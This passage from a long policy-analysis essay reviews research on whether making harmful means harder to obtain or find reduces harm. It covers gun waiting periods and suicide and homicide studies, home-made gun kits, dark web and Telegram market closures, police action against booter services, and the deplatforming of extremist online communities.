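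The usual interpretation is that the book influenced how people died but not how many did. The data are consistent with this but cannot rule out some additional deaths. The two increases total 274, less than 1% of the roughly 30,000 suicides in the United States each year, so ordinary variation in the total could hide a change of that size. Two years of data are also too few to reveal an existing trend, and the death counts do not show who had read the book. Still, the 31% rise is hard to dismiss. This case differs from the Kia and Hyundai thefts, where videos of a technique produced a large increase in total thefts.

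Even if information only changes which method people choose, it can increase deaths when the new method is more lethal. It could also make restricting access to a method less effective. Restriction saves lives partly because people who switch tend to use a less lethal method, and that tendency may depend on what they know. If people who had lost access to one method could easily learn which of the others were most lethal, more of them would die, even if no more of them switched.

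## Do waiting periods and other limits on guns reduce deaths?

A waiting period is a required delay, typically two to seven days, between buying a gun and taking it home. It does not change who may own a gun or what the gun can do, so any effect on deaths should come from the delay. That makes it a better test of friction than bans on toxic gas or pesticides, which also made a method less deadly. But many American waiting periods took effect alongside background checks, which do change who can buy a gun, so researchers have to separate the effects of the two.

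*Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (Edwards, Nesson and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways a waiting period could save lives. A person in a rage or a suicidal crisis may calm down before getting the gun. The inconvenience may also deter some people from buying a gun at all, which leaves fewer guns in circulation.

Giving people time to calm down can prevent only a limited share of gun suicides, because most people who die this way use a gun that was acquired well before their death. A conference version of the paper by Edwards and colleagues cites research in Tennessee and Washington State in which 5% of those who died had obtained the gun in the previous two weeks. In New Hampshire, at least 8% had bought or rented it within a week. If a wait had saved all of these people, gun suicides would have fallen by only about 5% to 8%. The possible reduction may be somewhat larger, since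 Tennessee already had a 15-day wait that may have prevented some suicides.

### Gun suicides

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, studied every change in state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. They compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with the change elsewhere over the same years, controlling for background checks and, in some versions, for income, poverty, alcohol consumption and age. Gun suicides fell by 7% to 11%.

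They then studied the Brady Act separately. This federal law required a five-day wait from February 1994 until instant background checks replaced it in November 1998. It created new waits in only 19 states, because the others already had a wait or instant checks. Congress set the timing, so the new waits were less likely to be a response to changes in violence already under way in those states. Gun suicides there fell by 6%.

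The suicide result is fragile, however. When Luca and colleagues allow each state its own long-run trend, the fall in gun suicides over the full period shrinks to between 1% and 4%, and suicides by other methods rise by about 5%, enough to offset the fall.

Edwards and colleagues allowed for such trends from the start. They used data from 1990 to 2013 and counted delays from gun permits as well as explicit waits. They found 2% to 5% fewer gun suicides and no significant increase in suicides by other methods. In the conference version, waits of a week or more did not reduce gun suicides more than shorter ones, as one would expect if most crises pass within a day or two. It is harder to explain why the reduction continued for a time after states repealed their waits. Edwards and colleagues suggest that buyers or sellers may not have known about the change.

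*State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024) estimated the effects of ten gun laws together, using data from 1979 to 2019. Its best estimate is that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by 2%, but the data are consistent with anything from a 9% fall to a 6% rise.

Some recent estimates are much larger. *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) used county records from 1959 to 2019 and found a 12% fall in gun suicides, with falls of 37% among white people and 40% among people aged 55 and over. The figures for these groups are hard to believe. They imply that about 39 in every 100,000 white people died by gun suicide each year before the laws, but the implied rate for the whole population, most of which was white, is below 8.

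In the states that repealed their laws, suicides without a gun rose by 12.6%, while gun suicides rose by only 4.5%. A law about buying guns should mainly affect gun suicides, so something else was probably changing in those states. Hadah and colleagues also found that each extra day of waiting saved more lives, which contradicts Edwards and colleagues.

Wisconsin repealed its 48-hour wait for handguns in June 2015. In *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, Powell (2026) estimates that the repeal raised handgun suicides by about 30% over the next four years. Powell's method compares each state with a weighted mix of other states and then combines the results. Wisconsin's own comparison contributes only about 10% of the estimate. The comparisons for Indiana and Mississippi contribute more than half, although neither state is on the paper's list of eight comparison states. An effect of 30% also seems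 too large, given how few suicides involve a newly bought gun. New Mexico may offer another test. In *New Mexico's Gun Waiting Period Gets Shut Down in Federal Court*, Cam Edwards (2026) reports that a federal court halted the state's seven-day wait in November 2026.

Simple comparisons between states are even less reliable. Psychiatric News' *Requiring Handgun Permits, Waiting Periods, and Licenses for Concealed Carry May Prevent Firearm Suicides* summarises an April 2026 analysis by Goh and colleagues that linked waiting periods to 13% lower gun suicide rates but could not establish that the waiting periods caused the difference. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* points out that states with strict gun laws generally have fewer guns to begin with. In 2020 the gun suicide rate was 1.8 per 100,000 in Massachusetts and 20.9 in Wyoming, and a waiting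 period could not explain much of that gap.

Waiting periods seem most likely to reduce deaths by a few per cent, and perhaps by more where people can't easily avoid the wait. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* describes research by Arnold and Priestley, who found that waits reduced gun suicides by about 5% and all suicides by 2%. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a wait, which suggests that some people who live closer cross the border to avoid it.

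| | Years | Gun suicides | Homicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues | 1970–2014 | −7% to −11% | −17% (gun homicides) |
| Edwards and colleagues | 1990–2013 | −2% to −5% | no significant change |
| Schell and colleagues | 1979–2019 | −2%, uncertain | −1%, uncertain (gun homicides) |
| Hadah and colleagues | 1959–2019 | −12% | not studied |

### Homicides

Researchers disagree more sharply about homicide. Luca and colleagues found that gun homicides fell by about 17%, both over the full period and under the Brady Act, while killings by other means did not change significantly. They estimate that the waits in force in 2014, in 16 states and the District of Columbia, were preventing about 750 gun homicides a year. Their error margins imply a fall of between 5% and 28%, and the estimated fall shrinks to about 12% when they add state trends to all their other adjustments.

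Edwards and colleagues found no significant change in homicide. They also found no effect on killings of spouses and partners, which a cooling-off period might seem especially likely to prevent. Schell and colleagues consider anything from a 13% fall in gun homicides to a 14% rise plausible, a range that narrowly excludes a fall of 17%.

*Homicide and Suicide Rates Associated With Implementation of the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act* (Ludwig and Cook, 2000), an earlier evaluation of the Act, also found no significant effect on homicide. Luca and colleagues argue that it misclassified 16 states, for example by treating some that already had a waiting period as if the Act had introduced one. But Edwards and colleagues also accounted for the older state waiting periods, so this mistake can't explain their result.

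There are several reasons to doubt the 17% figure. Edwards and colleagues found that states with more homicide were often less likely to adopt a delay, so homicide may already have been changing differently in states with and without waits. In Luca and colleagues' figures, gun homicides were already about 7% lower in the year before a wait began, though that could be chance. Other killings did not fall too, which supports the estimate, but most of the rise and fall in American homicide in the 1980s and 1990s was in killings with guns, so a state's gun homicides could have dropped for unrelated reasons while other killings stayed level.

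The size of the effect, a 17% reduction in gun homicides, is also hard to explain. According to a survey that Edwards and colleagues cite, about 80% of criminal offenders get their guns through secondary or illegal markets, where a waiting period at a shop does not apply. If that is also true of people who kill, a wait would have to stop about 85% of the killers who bought from a dealer to produce that reduction. Many of them will have bought the gun long before the killing.

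A wait could still reduce homicide by reducing the number of guns that people buy and later lose, sell or use in an argument. In *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership and Homicides*, Koenig and Schindler (2018) examined a six-month surge in demand for guns that began in late 2012. Handgun sales rose less in states with a purchase delay than in states without one, and homicide rates were 3% lower. An effect this small is easier to believe than a larger one, and the other studies could easily have missed it.

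The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has reviewed this research since 2016. The final scheduled edition of its review, announced in RAND (2026), covers 207 studies. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that RAND finds "moderate" evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides, and "limited" evidence that they reduce gun homicides and total suicides. The highest rating is "supportive". The ratings reflect how many sound studies agree on an outcome, not how large the effect is. The evidence is oddly stronger for total homicides than for gun homicides, though a delay in buying guns ought to affect gun homicides most.

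*Systematic review of the impact of interventions changing access to lethal means* (Shank, Smolenski and colleagues, *Injury Prevention*, 2025) is less encouraging about suicide. It covers 36 controlled studies, most of them about gun laws, and concludes that stricter laws were associated with "a small reduction, if any" in suicides. No high-quality randomised trials met its criteria. The two reviews are compatible if the true effect of a waiting period is a few per cent, since an effect that small is hard to detect in state death rates.

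### Guns that people already have

A waiting period affects only new purchases, so it does not address most of the risk in the United States, where a large share of households already own a gun. RAND reports that household gun ownership is associated with 60% of the variation in suicide rates between states, more than any other factor it examined, though Alaska and Colorado have considerably higher suicide rates than expected for their level of ownership.

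The best evidence on individual owners comes from California, which records handgun sales. *Handgun Ownership and Suicide in California* (Studdert, Zhang et al., 2020) followed 26.3 million adults who had not previously acquired a handgun, for up to 12 years from October 2004. About 676,000 of them acquired one. Men who owned handguns died by gun suicide at about eight times the rate of men who did not, and women who owned handguns at about 35 times the rate of women who did not. Owners' rate of suicide by any method was about three times as high as non-owners' among men and seven times as high among women. Owners were no more likely than non-owners to die by suicide using other methods.

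Selection must explain part of this difference, because some people buy a gun in order to end their lives. The risk was highest immediately after the purchase, which fits that explanation. Owners did not have more suicides by other methods, but this is weaker evidence against selection than it seems, since a person who bought a gun to end their life would probably use it. However, 52% of the gun suicides among owners happened more than a year after the person acquired their first handgun. Few of these people can have bought it to end their lives, though they may have differed from non-owners in other ways that the records do not show.

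Older studies also found that the risk of death is especially high just after a handgun purchase and stays elevated for years. Wintemute, Wright and colleagues (1999) tracked 238,292 Californian handgun buyers and found that suicide was their leading cause of death in the first year. In the first week, their rate of gun suicide was 57 times that of the general adult population. California had a 15-day wait at the time, so a two-week delay evidently does not deter everyone. Cummings and Koepsell, in *The Association Between the Purchase of a Handgun and Homicide or Suicide*, found that buying a handgun was associated with roughly double the risk of dying by suicide or homicide, and that the difference lasted more than five years. A short wait would do little to protect someone who becomes suicidal years after buying a gun.

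Many Israeli conscripts used to take their rifles home on weekend leave, but in 2006 the army began requiring them to leave the weapons at base. *Decrease in Suicide Rates After a Change of Policy Reducing Access to Firearms in Adolescents* (Lubin, Werbeloff and colleagues, 2010) reports that the suicide rate among soldiers then fell by 40%. Most of the decline was in gun suicides at weekends, and the weekday rate did not change significantly.

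Selection is much less of a problem here than in California, because the soldiers had not chosen to buy a gun and the army changed the rule for all of them. But there was no comparison group, and the yearly numbers were small, so an unusually bad period before the change could exaggerate its effect. The army was also expanding its other suicide prevention work, but better counselling should have reduced weekday suicides as well, so the timing suggests that the rifles mattered. If the rule had only postponed deaths until soldiers returned to base, weekday suicides should have risen.

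For a soldier on leave, the rule amounted to a wait of a few days. It probably did far more than American waiting periods because it applied to the weapon these young men would otherwise have had beside them. Waiting periods delay only new purchases, so an American who already owns a gun can still reach it in a minute.

Laws that require owners to keep guns away from children also make guns harder to get at home. Napoletano reports that RAND gives its highest rating to the evidence that such laws reduce gun suicides, accidental shootings and gun homicides among young people. Schell and colleagues associate them with 6% fewer gun deaths in the whole population and put the probability of some reduction at 98%. However, nobody has tested these laws in a randomised trial, and Sri Lanka's pesticide lockers had disappointing results when they were tested in one.

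Several American states also passed laws between 2018 and 2020 that let a court temporarily remove guns from people who seem to be in danger. In *Extreme Risk Protection Orders and Firearm and Nonfirearm Suicides in the US*, Brown, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) compared four of these states with eight that had no such law. They estimate that the laws prevented 675 gun suicides, with no measurable increase in suicides by other methods. Because a court order changes who may have a gun, this result is weaker evidence about the effect of delay than studies of waiting periods are.

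### How much the weapon matters

A gun is also more capable of killing than most weapons that people use in anger. In *Is Gun Control Likely to Reduce Violent Killings?* (1968), the American legal scholar Franklin Zimring used Chicago police records to compare gun and knife attacks. The two tended to start in similar ways, often with a quarrel, but the gun attacks were about five times as likely to kill. Many attackers did not seem set on killing, since they inflicted a single wound and stopped. Whether the victim lived depended a good deal on the weapon. Zimring was challenging criminologists who doubted that guns affected the number of killings because they thought a person determined to kill would find another way.

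People who want to kill may be more likely to choose guns. If so, the difference in deaths reflects the attackers' intentions, and taking away the guns would prevent fewer deaths than the comparison suggests. Zimring partly addressed this problem in 1972 by comparing shootings by calibre, and found that those with larger-calibre bullets were deadlier. Attackers seldom choose a calibre for a particular quarrel, so intention should matter less in that comparison.

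Braga and Cook (2018) repeated the test with better data in *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury in Criminal Assaults*. They studied all 221 gun homicides in Boston from 2010 to 2014 and a sample of 300 nonfatal shootings, and could establish the calibre in 367 cases. The odds of death were about 2.3 times as high with medium-calibre guns as with small-calibre guns, and 4.5 times as high with large-calibre guns as with small-calibre guns. Calibre was not significantly related to the circumstances of the attack or to signs of the attacker's determination, such as the number of wounds.

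Braga and Cook calculate that Boston would have had about 40% fewer gun homicides if every attacker had used a small-calibre gun, even with the same number of shootings. That reduction is well over twice the largest estimate for waiting periods. The calculation assumes that attackers with weaker guns would not have fired more often or aimed differently, and no government has tried replacing larger-calibre guns with small-calibre ones. Still, it is strong evidence that capability affects how many people die once an attack begins.

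Capability also matters when people are not determined. Many of the attackers Zimring described had a passing motive and no plan. They killed because a powerful weapon was within easy reach, and making it either less powerful or harder to reach would have saved some of the victims. The same is true of suicide, since an attempt with a gun is much more likely to be fatal than most others.

### Gun kits

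Home-made guns became easier to make, while their capability stayed about the same. American law has long allowed people to make guns for their own use, but this took skill and equipment, so for decades it was mostly a hobby. In the 2010s, companies began to sell kits that an ordinary buyer could turn into a working pistol. Many sellers treated the kits as parts rather than firearms and sold them without a background check or a serial number. The finished pistol was no more powerful than one from a shop.

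Police forces reported recovering 1,629 suspected home-made guns in 2017 and 19,273 in 2021, almost 12 times as many, according to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that traces guns for the police. Better recognition and reporting by the police explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it. The legal right to make a gun had not changed, and skilled hobbyists could have made one long before the increase.

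The kits were most useful to people who could not pass a background check, such as teenagers and people with serious criminal convictions. Their alternatives were theft, a private sale or an illegal dealer. A kit removed a legal barrier for them as well as the need for skill. Convenience alone does not explain who wanted the kits, because a person who could pass a check could buy a finished pistol with less trouble.

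An ATF rule that took effect in August 2022 treated many of these kits as firearms, so sellers needed a licence and had to add serial numbers and run background checks. Recoveries rose by 34% in 2022, to 25,785, and by 7% in 2023, to 27,490. Some of the guns recovered in 2023 probably came from kits sold before the rule, and several states had passed their own restrictions, so these totals don't isolate the rule's effect. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. It held that federal gun law covers at least some kits, but left room for later disputes about particular products.

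Even the rise before 2022 does not show how many more shootings the kits caused. Home-made guns were only about 4% of the guns police sent to the ATF for tracing in 2021, and some of the people who used them would otherwise have got a gun on the street. Estimating the number of added shootings would require knowing how many buyers would have gone without a gun if nobody had sold them a kit.

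## What happens when illegal online markets become harder to use?

When police close an illegal website, its customers can often find another the same evening. Displacement should therefore be easier for them than it was for motorcycle thieves or handgun buyers. Police have closed dozens of illegal markets since 2013, which gives researchers many chances to check which customers move to another site and which stop buying.

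### What a dark web market adds to drug dealing

The dark web is a part of the internet that people can reach only with special software, usually the Tor browser, which hides the location of both the visitor and the site. Silk Road, which opened there in 2011, sold drugs much like an ordinary online shop sells books. Buyers on such a market search listings, compare prices and read reviews. They pay in cryptocurrency, and the site usually holds the money in escrow, releasing it to the seller once the parcel arrives by post.

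Someone buying drugs on an online market doesn't need to know or meet a dealer, but has to install the software, obtain cryptocurrency, give a stranger a delivery address and wait several days. Most of the setup is only needed once, so the market is fairly convenient for someone who buys every month, though not for someone who wants drugs tonight.

Barratt, Ferris and Winstock (2014), in *Use of Silk Road, the Online Drug Marketplace*, analysed answers that 9,470 recent drug buyers gave in late 2012. In the United States, 65% had heard of Silk Road and 18% had taken drugs bought there, compared with 53% and 7% in Australia and 40% and 10% in Britain. Most people who knew about the market had not used it, so awareness alone was not enough to make people use it. About two-thirds said they stayed away because they could already get the drugs they wanted, which was the most common reason, and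 around half feared getting caught.

Between 67% and 69% of people who bought drugs on these markets mentioned convenience, but more mentioned a wider range of drugs (75% to 89%) or better quality (72% to 77%). Range and quality are closer to capability, since they concern what a buyer can get at all.

Most customers seem to have been drug users already. In 2016 the Global Drug Survey, the annual online questionnaire that Barratt and colleagues used for their data, found that about 5% of people who bought on the dark web had not taken drugs before. This figure doesn't show whether existing users took more. For a second study, published in 2016, Barratt and colleagues interviewed 17 Silk Road customers. Some had started using drugs, or gone back to them, because of the site, and many described taking a lot of drugs in their first few months on it. Others found it easier to hold back, because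 they could reorder at any time and no longer kept a large stock at home. The sample was too small to show which response was more common.

The share of the survey's respondents who got drugs through illegal online markets rose from about 5% in 2014 to about 15% in 2020. The share among all drug users is probably much lower, because the respondents are volunteers who fill in long online questionnaires about drugs. Even in 2020, most of these unusually well-informed respondents still bought drugs elsewhere.

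### What happens after a closure

Sales on dark web markets grew after police closed Silk Road in 2013 and its successor in 2014, according to research discussed in *Lost in the Dream?* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018). Another study cited in the paper linked the growth to news coverage of the closures. That would be an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, because people who read that police have shut a drug market also learn that such markets exist.

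The 2014 closure was part of Operation Onymous, in which police from 17 countries took down many sites at once. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) summarises a study of the operation's effects by Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017). The number of active dealers fell for around two months. Drug purchases fell by less, and the operation had no lasting effect on trade.

In 2017 police tried a different approach with Operation Bayonet, which closed two markets one after the other. In early July the FBI closed AlphaBay, a leading market with a reported 40,000 sellers and 200,000 buyers, without announcing that it was responsible. Many users moved to a smaller market called Hansa, which Dutch police had secretly taken over. The Dutch ran Hansa for 27 days and switched off the encryption of private messages so they could read customers' addresses. On 20 July they closed it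 and announced what they had done.

Van Wegberg and Verburgh looked at where the sellers went next. They identified all 220 sellers who joined the forum of Dream Market, the largest remaining site, in July and August. They then looked for where each had traded before, using a search engine that matched usernames and encryption keys across markets. They traced 131 of them, or 60%, to AlphaBay, Hansa or both. About half of the 220 came from AlphaBay alone and only 2% from Hansa alone. They found no history for the other 89.

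Sellers from AlphaBay began arriving as soon as it closed, and two-thirds of all traceable sellers kept both their old name and their old key. The number of sellers without a history, by contrast, started to climb just after the Hansa announcement. Van Wegberg and Verburgh infer that many experienced sellers had abandoned their identities, losing months or years of good reviews.

This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. A seller who successfully changes identity looks like a beginner. Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay, so few of its sellers would have turned up anyway. On the day of the Hansa announcement, the FBI also admitted that it had closed AlphaBay, which gave AlphaBay's sellers a new reason to hide. And 220 is very small compared with AlphaBay's 40,000 sellers. Most of the rest may have gone to other markets, stopped selling or never joined the forum.

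There is still good reason to expect distrust to do more damage than a closure. A closure adds some effort once, but distrust lowers the chance of success that people expect from every later purchase, wherever they make it. Joining a new site takes a seller a few hours, whereas building a reputation takes months. After an ordinary closure, the seller can keep that reputation by signing a message with the same encryption key as before, which proves to buyers that they are dealing with the same person. After Hansa, the same signature might have connected the new account to a police file, so sellers had to choose between their reputation and their safety. Buyers were also at risk, since police might have been running any of the markets still open.

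The closure of Archetyp in June 2025 was more ordinary. German police led the operation against this European drug market, which had more than half a million users and 17,000 listings. Fares, writing for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, describes how sellers reappeared on dark web forums within hours, proved who they were and directed customers to rival sites. Archetyp had itself grown by taking in sellers from closed markets, and had encouraged them to bring signed proof of their old identities.

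The move did not go smoothly. Within 48 hours, swindlers had opened a fake "Archetyp V2" and were impersonating well-known sellers. The new arrivals overloaded one rival, Abacus, which disappeared a few weeks later, probably with its customers' money. Criminals had created some of the same distrust that Dutch police created deliberately at Hansa. Fares relies on forum posts rather than sales figures. The posts are good evidence that committed sellers regroup quickly, but casual buyers who gave up would have had little reason to post.

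### Markets on an ordinary messaging app

Illegal online markets can grow large without the protection of the dark web. The largest so far, Huione Guarantee (later renamed Haowang Guarantee), ran on Telegram, a messaging app that people can install in a minute. The market belonged to Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. Thousands of merchants used its Chinese-language chat groups to sell stolen personal data, fake investment websites and money laundering services, mainly to gangs running online scams.

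The main American findings are in *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025), from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). It describes a market that worked much like one on the dark web "but on the open internet", and cites an estimate by the analysis firm Chainalysis that the market had processed at least $49 billion in cryptocurrency since 2021. RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a 2026 commentary by the founder of Elliptic, another such firm, gives a figure of at least $31 billion. Even this lower figure is about 30 times AlphaBay's total and more than 140 times Silk Road's $216 million.

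These totals exaggerate the difference. When a merchant launders a million dollars, the whole million may count as turnover, whereas a drug sale counts only for the price of the drugs. FinCEN traced at least $4 billion in illicit proceeds to the entire Huione Group between August 2021 and January 2025. The scam industry was also growing fast in those years, and its buyers were organised businesses with plenty of money.

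Huione had other advantages besides convenience. RUSI reports that the group had close links to Cambodia's ruling family, so its merchants may not have worried much about arrest and may have seen little reason to put effort into hiding. The market still needed a way to make strangers trust each other, so it required each merchant to leave a deposit, which it could use to compensate a cheated customer.

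In May 2025 FinCEN proposed cutting Huione Group off from American banks, and Telegram then banned thousands of the market's channels. According to FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group a Financial Institution Operating Outside the United States* (2026), Huione announced that the market would close and directed its customers to another, Tudou Guarantee, in which it had already arranged to buy a stake. Telegram banned the channels of a third market, Xinbi Guarantee, at about the same time, but Xinbi opened new ones, so customers of either banned market only had to join a different chat group in the same app.

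Reports differ on how much trade survived the bans. Schneier's *Telegram Hosting World's Largest Darknet Market* quotes a *Wired* report, based on Elliptic's data, that trade dropped briefly and then reached close to $2 billion a month across Tudou and Xinbi, more than ever before. *Crypto darknet markets surge on Telegram after Huione Guarantee shutdown*, from crypto.news, reports Chainalysis's finding that the rivals had handled only a fraction of Huione's historical volume. But that finding compares a newer market's trade with about four years of Huione's. Elliptic's $31 billion for Huione averages less than $1 billion a month, so by Elliptic's figures the bans seem to have reduced trade very little.

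Authorities later applied stronger pressure. Tudou, which had handled $14.6 billion, closed in early 2026 after action by Chinese police. By then Telegram had decided to stop prohibiting these markets, and RUSI reports that Xinbi grew to more than half a million users. *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026) describes how the United States imposed sanctions on Xinbi in September 2026, seized $52.8 million from wallets connected to it and obtained a warrant for its Telegram channels. Seizing the money may hurt Xinbi more than taking its channels, because it can open new channels for free, but merchants now have reason to doubt that their deposits are safe.

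### Attacks for hire

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services known as booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month, and their customers need almost no technical skill. Police believe many of the customers are minors. Some want to knock an opponent out of an online game, and others want to disrupt a school exam.

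These customers put little effort even into protecting themselves. After police seized a large group of booters in December 2022, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues recorded visits to the seized addresses (*Assessing the Aftermath*, 2025). Only about 2% came through a service that hides the user's location, and none came through Tor.

A small obstacle to payment had a large effect on one booter. When PayPal closed the booter's accounts, only 11% of the customers who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. The attacks worked as well as before, and anyone could buy Bitcoin. Some of the other 89% may have gone to a competitor or lost interest for other reasons. Still, every customer of a dark web drug market faces a similar obstacle, because they have to pay in cryptocurrency.

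Police have closed booters several times, and the effects on the number of attacks worldwide are easier to measure than the effects on drug sales. Researchers run decoy computers that look like the badly configured machines booters exploit, and count the attacks that try to use them. Collier and colleagues estimated the effects of the events up to 2018 in this way, and Vu and colleagues combined such counts with other records for the later ones:

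| Event | Fall in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| A forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police close one large booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| FBI seizes 49 addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | at most about 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 more addresses, May 2023 | no clear effect | – |

The estimate for December 2022 may be too high because attacks often fall around Christmas. Two of the four sets of records that Vu and colleagues used also show a significant fall in December 2021, when there was no such operation.

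The 2022 seizures took down 48 booters, half of those in operation. Of these, 25 came back, typically within a day, most of them at an address very similar to the old one. But the new addresses got 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones had. Many customers either didn't find the new site or no longer trusted the service.

Still, the number of attacks recovered within six weeks, partly because the two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, escaped both rounds of seizures. New booters also opened. And a few heavy users can do a great deal of damage after casual visitors leave. One customer, probably a reseller, was still sending hundreds of automated requests a day to a seized booter months after it had closed. Vu and colleagues conclude that a smaller and more committed group remained, which would also explain why the second round achieved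 so little. All 11 booters seized in May 2023 came back, and nine of them had already come back once before.

Police also tried to spread distrust. Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters that let people register and then warned them that they were dealing with the police. The fake sites received about 7,000 visits in two months, but interest mostly faded within about a week of its peak. Users of a large hacking forum warned each other about the traps, and fear of arrest was a more common topic than five years earlier. Nobody can say how many attacks the fake sites prevented, because they ran alongside the seizures.

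The removal of HackForums' booter section in October 2016 is better evidence about discoverability than the closure of a booter, which makes the service unavailable. Many booters advertised in the section, and customers compared them there. HackForums had no control over the booters themselves, but they became harder to find, and attacks fell for longer than after any of the seizures. Other events may have contributed. Police had arrested the alleged operators of a major booter seven weeks earlier, and in December they arrested 34 people across several countries in an operation against booter customers.

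The most direct test of what happens when people look for a booter was a series of Google adverts that the NCA paid for from late December 2017 to June 2018. The adverts appeared when people in Britain searched for booters and warned that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, setting both to 100 in June 2016. During 2017 the trend was a rise of 3.2 points per period in Britain and 5.3 in the United States. While the adverts ran, the trend was almost flat in Britain, at −0.1, but steepened to 6.8 in the United States. British attacks began to grow again a couple of months after the adverts stopped.

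Collier and colleagues think the adverts kept new customers out, since people who already had an account with a booter had no need to search for one. They attribute the effect to the warning in the adverts, because many customers believed that using a booter was more or less legal. The result suggests that people are easy to put off while they are still looking. It is weaker evidence that making a service harder to find would have the same effect, because anyone who ignored the warning could still find a booter.

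There are other reasons for caution. A British court sentenced a man for his part in a large booter just before the adverts began, though Collier and colleagues estimate that the sentence reduced attacks on Britain for only about three weeks. Collier and colleagues also had to assume that most attacks on British targets came from people in Britain. Vu and colleagues report that later campaigns in other European countries had mixed results.

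The NCA has since tried hiding booters as well. Between April and August 2024 it sent Google at least 25 requests to remove them from search results, and booters have almost disappeared from search engines. Comparing attack numbers before and after that change would test discoverability better than the adverts did, but the attack records that Vu and colleagues analysed end in June 2023.

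## Does making extremist content harder to find reduce harm?

A ban on an extremist group can affect how many people see the group's content, how extreme the remaining members become, and how much violence people commit, and it may succeed on one of these measures but fail on another. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* notes that researchers have not agreed on whether deplatforming (removing people or groups from an online service) works. They disagree partly because they measure different things. Most count posts, users or views, fewer check whether the remaining members become more hostile, and hardly any measure violence.

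### Bans on large platforms

In the summer of 2015 Reddit, a site of user-run forums, banned a forum that ridiculed fat people and had more than 150,000 subscribers, and a racist forum with more than 20,000. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) followed about 25,500 people who had posted in them at least five times, and matched each with a similar user of related forums that Reddit had not banned. Of the people from the fat-shaming forum, 21% stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of their matches. The difference was smaller for the racist forum (19% against 16%), though its members also deleted their accounts more often.

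The people who stayed posted about as much as their matches did, but their use of hateful words fell by 81% in one group and 91% in the other, relative to those matches. With a longer, automatically generated word list, the falls were 59% and 82%. These figures somewhat overstate the ban's effect, because the counts from before it seem to include posts in the banned forums, and closing those forums was bound to lower the counts. It is more telling that hateful words did not become significantly more common in the forums members moved to. The replacement forums they set up died out or Reddit shut them within weeks.

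All of this concerns only Reddit, and Chandrasekharan and colleagues accept that the behaviour may have moved to other sites. Some of it moved to Voat, a more permissive rival. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) describes an influx after the June ban that crashed Voat's servers. It is hard to say how many people moved permanently. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) finds that activity on Voat and talk of migrating there could diverge after Reddit acted, so neither reliably shows how many people migrated.

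Facebook has tried removing only the leaders of hate organisations. Thomas and Wahedi (2023), in *Disrupting hate*, studied six operations in which the company removed several hundred core members of an organisation at once. Both work for Meta, which owns Facebook, and could see what 26,359 people in the organisations' audiences viewed and posted afterwards. On average, these people had seen 4.9 items of hateful content a day, and this fell by nearly half an item, or about 10%. Views still fell when Thomas and Wahedi left out everything the removed members had written.

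The people who had seen the least of an organisation's posts immediately saw less hateful content. Its closest followers at first viewed and posted more hateful content than before, but within two months they had dropped below their starting level. Thomas and Wahedi interpret this as the community breaking up without its leaders. They may be right, but Facebook's records would not distinguish followers who had lost interest from those who had found the organisation on another site.

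### Communities that rebuild elsewhere

Two Reddit communities built their own websites when Reddit acted against them. The_Donald supported Donald Trump, and Reddit stopped most of its members from posting in February 2020. Incels was for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, and Reddit banned it in November 2017. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after. Their fitted trends imply these daily levels on either side of the move:

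| Per day | The_Donald, before | The_Donald, after | Incels, before | Incels, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New members | 215 | 137 | 225 | 10 |
| Active users | 7,593 | 2,819 | 960 | 183 |
| Posts | 26,650 | 12,234 | 4,840 | 2,189 |

Both communities lost well over half of their active users, and Incels almost stopped recruiting. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues attribute this to the loss of a large platform, because people on Reddit can easily come across such communities and conveniently read them. Anyone could still visit the new websites, but they had to know about them and go to them separately.

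The Incels figures overstate the loss, though. Another Reddit forum, Braincels, became popular after the ban and stayed open until October 2019, so some of the missing recruits had probably joined it instead.

The people who moved had been unusually active on Reddit. Among those whom Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could match by username, the typical The_Donald user posted about 43% less after the move, and the typical Incels user about 31% less. The most active 25% cut back most, to roughly a quarter of their earlier posting, which seems to be evidence against the fear that a ban energizes the most committed members. I would not rely on that last figure alone, because people selected for an unusually busy few months tend to post less afterwards anyway.

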